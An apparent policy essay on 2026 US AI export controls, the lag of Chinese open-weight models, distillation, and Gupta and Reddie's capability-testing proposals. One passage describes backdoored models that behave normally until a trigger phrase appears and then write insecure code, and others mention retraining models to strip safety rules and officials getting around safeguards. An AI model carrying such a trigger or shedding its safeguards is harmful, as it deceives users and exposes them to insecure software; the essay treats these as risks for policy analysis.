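In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5 to a small group. Days later, on 12 June, the government ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), carried by ABC News. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the order neither specified the security concern nor followed a transparent legal process. Chow (2026) wrote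 in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The episode disproves the prediction that the United States would not control AI software, but whether it should is less clear. The order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, but it also cut off American customers. Such controls can keep the best American models from foreign users, but they don't work on Chinese models that are already public, such as R1, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

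### How far behind are Chinese models in late 2026?

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. Moonshot released the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

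Other measures show a larger gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 comparison for Epoch AI, found that GLM 5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

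| Measure | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Private benchmarks are probably a better guide to real ability than public ones, because developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or accidentally. All these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. For both reasons, the true gap is probably larger than three months.

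Some of China's progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI made an early accusation of this kind against DeepSeek. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China concluded in a joint report that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also said that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

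If they are right, the small gap makes Chinese laboratories look more capable than they would be alone. A developer who copies a leading model's answers can follow it closely, but needs other methods to overtake it. Distillation also weakens the case for chip controls, because it lets a company benefit from American compute without owning the chips. Banning Chinese models in the United States would not stop distillation, which requires only access to an American model.

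### Should the United States restrict Chinese models?

American companies already use Chinese models widely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how common the models are. The chairmen attribute the demand to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and say no American open-weight model combines all three. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after their report, but the model was still about three months behind Kimi.

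Some of the chairmen's concerns are about the models themselves. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, write insecure code. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a trigger, and publishing the weights doesn't reveal it, because nobody can yet read a model's full behaviour from its parameters. The risk is plausible, but that isn't evidence that any developer has planted such a trigger.

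Weak safeguards are a better-documented problem. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its safety rules, and the Firefox tests show how much damage an attacker could do. But American open-weight models carry the same risk, and banning American companies from using GLM 5.3 would not stop criminals from using it.

Another concern is that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The risk is greatest when people use a Chinese company's own app, which sends their data to that company. Running the weights on American servers substantially reduces this risk, as the chairmen acknowledge, though the state could still press a developer to alter its next model.

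The chairmen also compare Chinese models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model keeps working without its maker and can be replaced without rebuilding a physical network. Still, replacement can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system.

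A general ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce, because a company can rename and retrain a model, and the chairmen found much of the use hard to track. It would also raise costs for companies that have no equally good American substitute. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reported in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen propose narrower limits that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they also propose building up American alternatives.

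Such limits fit the risks better than Hawley's bill did. A hidden trigger could be disastrous in software that runs a power grid but would do much less harm in a program that summarises customer complaints. Limits on particular uses would also leave American researchers free to download Chinese models and test them for such triggers.

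## What does Gupta want US policy to do instead?

Gupta and Reddie want the government to test what AI systems can do and base its controls on the results, instead of using compute as a measure of danger. In 2023 they asked for better chip thresholds, in 2024 for tests of particular harmful uses, and in 2026 for a permanent testing system to signal when the Commerce Department should change its rules. Such tests would give officials better evidence than compute alone. Gupta and Reddie are less convincing on how a test result should change a chip threshold, and their definition of a dangerous system covers most of the strongest general models.

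### Chip thresholds for particular kinds of work

In 2023, Gupta and Reddie argued that a single threshold cannot suit all AI models, because models use chips differently. Transformers, the design behind language models, do far fewer calculations than convolutional networks on each byte they read from memory, so memory speed often limits them. Gupta and Reddie recommended justifying thresholds with tools such as the roofline model, which estimates how fast a chip can run a given program:

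attainable speed = the smaller of (peak calculation speed) and (memory speed × calculations per byte)

A limit on peak speed restricts calculation-heavy work but not memory-heavy work, as a comparison of the H20 and H100 shows. The H20 performs up to 148 trillion calculations a second and reads about 4 terabytes a second from memory, while the H100 performs 989 trillion and reads 3.35 terabytes. A program that does 500 calculations per byte reaches peak speed on both chips, so the H100 runs it nearly seven times as fast. A program that does 10 calculations per byte reaches 40 trillion calculations a second on the H20 and only 33.5 trillion on the H100.

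Gupta and Reddie wanted the Commerce Department to update the threshold figures every two years and reconsider the underlying metrics every five, with advice from academics and industry. They also proposed a standing technical committee to help officials judge companies that apply for licences. In their conclusion, however, they call for the controls to change every year, which contradicts that timetable. Even a yearly update would have been slow, since Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule.

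They also wanted chip companies to have to enter MLPerf, a public set of speed tests, before they could get an export licence. But a company that wants a licence has a reason to make its chip look slow, so the government would need someone else to run or check the tests.

### Tests for particular harmful uses

*Whack-a-Chip*, a November 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues, proposed benchmarks (standard tests) instead of the finer thresholds they had asked for earlier. The government would name the uses of AI that harm public safety, keep an up-to-date benchmark for each one, and compare the best results with what Chinese models can do. Researchers would also train models for these tasks on restricted hardware to estimate how far a country without the best chips could get. The paper suggested giving the benchmarks to the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology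 (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

If an American team succeeds with weak chips, a Chinese team probably can too. If the American team fails, officials learn much less about China's capabilities, because a Chinese team might have better algorithms, private data or smuggled chips.

### What does the data-centric paper add?

In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (September 2024), Gupta and colleagues argue that a model poses a risk only in combination with particular data and a particular use. They return to the 2023 comparison with engines and fuel, and say that regulators measure the engine (now the model) and ignore the fuel (the data).

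Its clearest evidence that a small model can beat a much larger one at the task it specialises in comes from a test in which models outline the object that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, well above the 73.4 scored by PaliGemma, a more general Google model with 3 billion parameters.

The paper also argues against thresholds on training compute with a weaker example, reporting that in under a year, image-recognition models became more accurate while needing 42 percent fewer operations. But its figures, 17.6 and 10.2 billion operations, are for processing one image with a finished model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) supports the broader point with data on more than 5,000 language models, showing that the model size needed for competitive scores had fallen more than tenfold in a year. A smaller model is not always cheaper to train,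 but it runs on cheaper hardware, which matters more to someone who downloads it.

The paper recommends applying existing laws on personal information, classified material and images of child abuse to training data. Developers could filter out such material before paying for compute, and they would also document where their data came from. The paper also sketches a new test, based on the hypothesis that a model first learns the form of a good answer, which depends mostly on the model's size, and then improves mostly through better data. A regulator who knew which stage a model had reached could ask for a smaller model or for the removal of particular data.

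Filtering works best against what the paper calls retrieval, when a model repeats something from its training data. A model is very unlikely to reveal a social security number it has never seen. Filtering works much less well against derivation, when a model combines harmless facts into something sensitive. For example, a model that learns programming from ordinary code may also learn to find security flaws, and removing any single document wouldn't prevent this. The paper acknowledges that derivation is harder to measure and may be the greater concern.

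### Why did compute become the measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame both research findings and administrative convenience. Researchers had found that language models improve predictably with more compute, data and parameters. In 2020, the policy analyst Ben Buchanan called data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad" and argued that compute gave the United States the most leverage, because so few companies make advanced chips. Officials can also count, license and inspect chips.

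According to Gupta and Reddie, officials then went from treating compute as a bottleneck for research to treating it as a sign of danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, cited cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as reasons for regulating powerful models, but set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, regardless of what a model could do.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the usual case for governing AI through compute, which is that governments can detect it, deny it to others and measure it. These are good reasons to control compute even if it is a poor measure of danger. But Ansari criticises fixed thresholds. The compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, or grown about sixteenfold every two years, so a threshold that once covered only the frontier soon covers much more.

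Gupta and Reddie's main strategic objection is that small, specialised systems escape controls on compute. They cite models trained on permitted chips, although the evidence about Tencent's chips is weak. They have a better example from the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces already run models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. No threshold designed for frontier models would cover these systems.

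Gupta and Reddie object on political grounds that rules without a defined harm turn into bargaining over industry. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on American companies and damage to diplomacy, not the weapons the rule was supposed to prevent. Later in 2025, President Trump approved H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had to show these changes were safe, because nobody had defined the danger. This describes the debate fairly, but a definition alone would probably not have changed the outcome, because a president who wants to sell chips can ignore a test result as easily as a threshold unless Congress makes the test binding.

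### What does the Zhousidun dataset show?

Gupta and Reddie cite Zhousidun, the public set of 608 labelled images of American and allied warships, as their Chinese example of a small military system. Researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found it online in August 2023. In their May 2024 paper, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on it and measured the model's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the targets and falls as it raises more false alarms.

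| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own test images | 0.926 |
| Simulated images of a destroyer at sea | 0.45 |

The high score comes from only 51 images, from the same collection as the training images. On the simulated images, the model found about a quarter of the components. The authors concluded that it had "limited targeting capabilities in the real world" and that no military was likely to use it in its current form, though they considered it a promising start.

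They also could not establish who had made the dataset or why. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but they wrote that the creator could have been an academic, a navy scientist or a student hoping to impress defence employers. In *The LLM Mirage*, however, Gupta and Reddie write that the dataset was created to train a model "designed to identify and target" radar and missile components. They cite the 2024 paper for this and give no new evidence. The experiment does show that poor data, not a shortage of compute, held the model back. That supports the argument for paying attention to data, but the model is not an example of a working weapon that got around the chip controls.

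The 2024 paper also recommends repeating the exercise whenever a rival's data becomes public. American analysts would train their own model on the data, test it on simulated scenes and use the results to estimate the rival's abilities. This is a sensible use of leaked data, provided that analysts don't assume they know what each dataset is for.

### How do the authors define AI weaponization?

*The LLM Mirage* proposes a definition that does not mention compute. A system counts as weaponized if someone intends to use it for certain effects or if it is already capable of producing them. The definition has five main parts:

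- **"Intentional employment"** covers deliberate misuse. It separates a terrorist group from a scientist who studies poisons.
- **"Objective immediate capability"** covers what a system can do now, whatever its developer intended. The authors' examples are designing new pathogens and producing attacks on unknown software flaws.
- **"Physical, digital, or psychological harm"** includes violence, cyberattacks and propaganda on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt elections and other civic processes.
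- **Asymmetric advantage in conflict** covers systems that could change the outcome of a war without directly causing harm, for example by improving logistics or intelligence analysis. One version of the paper requires a "decisive" advantage, while another drops that word.
- **"Materially facilitate"** covers systems that greatly reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs.

The authors don't count a crop-monitoring model as weaponized if it would need substantial retraining or redesign to recognise military targets. They want to protect civilian research that could have a military use only after a lot more work. But the Zhousidun experiment suggests that a few hundred labelled images can be a useful start, so retraining may be easier than the exclusion assumes. One version of the paper counts a system as weaponized if it needs only "trivial modification", while the other says "low-resource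 modifications", which could include a good deal of retraining that takes few resources.

The emphasis on effects comes from the laws of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to review whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon. The comparison is helpful but limited, because these reviews concern weapons a country wants for itself, not goods it sells abroad. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although its military reviews new weapons.

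The clause on immediate capability creates the biggest problem. GLM 5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, would qualify even though people also use it for ordinary programming. So would most models equally good with code. The paper says a large model can fall outside the definition when it has benign uses and no credible misuse, but a strong general model nearly always has some credible misuse. The paper also doesn't specify whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off, which could determine whether the model meets the definition.

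Officials would therefore still need a cut-off, such as the number of attacks a model can produce for a given budget. Companies would lobby over that cut-off too, but it would at least measure a dangerous capability.

### How would a test result change an export rule?

Gupta and Reddie want AI models tested in three areas: cyberattacks, military functions such as recognising targets, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each benchmark would specify the data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. The tests would measure whether a model can complete a dangerous task, since a model can answer questions about a subject without being able to do the work.

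The tests would cover the whole AI triad. Chipmakers would have to lend evaluators new hardware to get an export licence, and companies with large private datasets would have to provide a representative sample. Academics and other trusted researchers would then build the best systems they could from these resources. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, would supply a secure facility with no outside connection. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would design the tests. If the tests showed that cheaper hardware was enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

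For example, suppose a system passes CAISI's hacking test if it finds and exploits half of 100 planted flaws within a week.

1. In January, the cheapest system that passes uses 100 chips, each with a total processing performance of 5,000. Exporters already need a licence to sell these chips to China.
2. In June, a university team passes with a better algorithm and 100 chips that score 1,400 each, about as much as a mid-range gaming card. Exporters can sell those chips to China freely.
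3. CAISI reports the result, and the Commerce Department lowers its limit from 4,800 to just under 1,400.

A buyer could easily avoid the new limit by ordering 200 chips that score 700 each, for the same total of 140,000. The department could limit the total instead, as its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad does, but that rule starts at 12 million. A limit of 140,000 would be about 86 times lower and would apply to a cluster of 28 A100s. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues had warned that lowering the limits to cover all chips would cost American companies dearly and still fail.

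Fixing vulnerable software or restricting the model would be a better response to such a result than trying to control gaming cards. The 2026 framework allows for this because test results could also lead to controls on software, an option Gupta and colleagues largely rejected in 2024. Tests could also justify looser rules, since the case for restricting a new chip is weaker if it gives no real help with any dangerous task.

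Gupta and Reddie concede that companies can tailor their systems to a benchmark and that central testing can favour insiders with access to it. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess, publish overall results and give outside researchers and civil society a say. These are good safeguards, but Gupta and Reddie would also require anyone who deploys or exports "advanced capabilities" to show that these capabilities do not materially increase risk. Unless "advanced" is defined narrowly, that would burden start-ups and universities much as the Hawley bill they opposed would.

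### What has Washington adopted?

The closest official counterpart to Gupta and Reddie's proposal is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It classifies models by their performance on hacking tests instead of their training compute, as the two had recommended five months earlier, but differs from their proposal in most other ways.

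| | Gupta and Reddie's proposal | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Cyberattacks, military functions and weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks |
| Who is in charge | CAISI designs the tests | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered |
| Openness | Public methods and overall results, with some redactions | Classified |
| Participation | Required | Voluntary |
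| Consequence | New export thresholds | Government access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the original draft included a request for access up to 90 days before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by early August.

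Washington has moved away from the openness that Gupta and Reddie wanted. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported that a testing body linked to the Commerce Department had been told to stop publishing reports on leading models. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart still released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a Chinese model in much the way *Whack-a-Chip* had proposed. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

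Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a control is justified. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the end of the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, but outsiders had no stated standard for judging either the restrictions or their removal.

Evaluators are also not fully independent of AI companies. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Gupta and Reddie wanted more distance between evaluators and the companies they assess, though Meta's stake does not make the test biased.

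### Are frontier language models less important for war?

Gupta and Reddie argue that in a conflict between great powers, "the most consequential AI applications are not frontier large language models" but specialised systems for tasks such as recognising targets. Their reasoning is about cost. If a $2,000 drone destroys a $2 million vehicle in one attempt out of ten, the attacker spends $20,000 for each vehicle and the defender loses 100 times as much. If a small AI model raises the success rate to one in five, the defender loses 200 times as much. The United States is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on expensive ships and aircraft.

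Events later in 2026 made the claim about frontier models much harder to defend. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. By early June it had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Even so, a country that could secretly read its enemy's communications might gain more from that than from better drones.

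Gupta and Reddie's definition covers dangerous capabilities at any scale, and one of their examples is a model that discovers software vulnerabilities by itself, so their framework would cover Mythos Preview. They also say that compute is relevant but a poor substitute for defining and testing danger. However, their ranking of specialised systems above frontier language models now looks wrong, at least for cyber conflict.

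The hacking results also suggest that compute affects who gets a capability first and efficiency affects how soon others follow. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cybersecurity by only six to seven months. Gupta and Reddie's tests could measure this delay for each dangerous task. If a capability reaches cheap hardware within months, defenders need to use that time to fix their software, but if it takes years, chip controls have a much better chance of keeping it from a rival.
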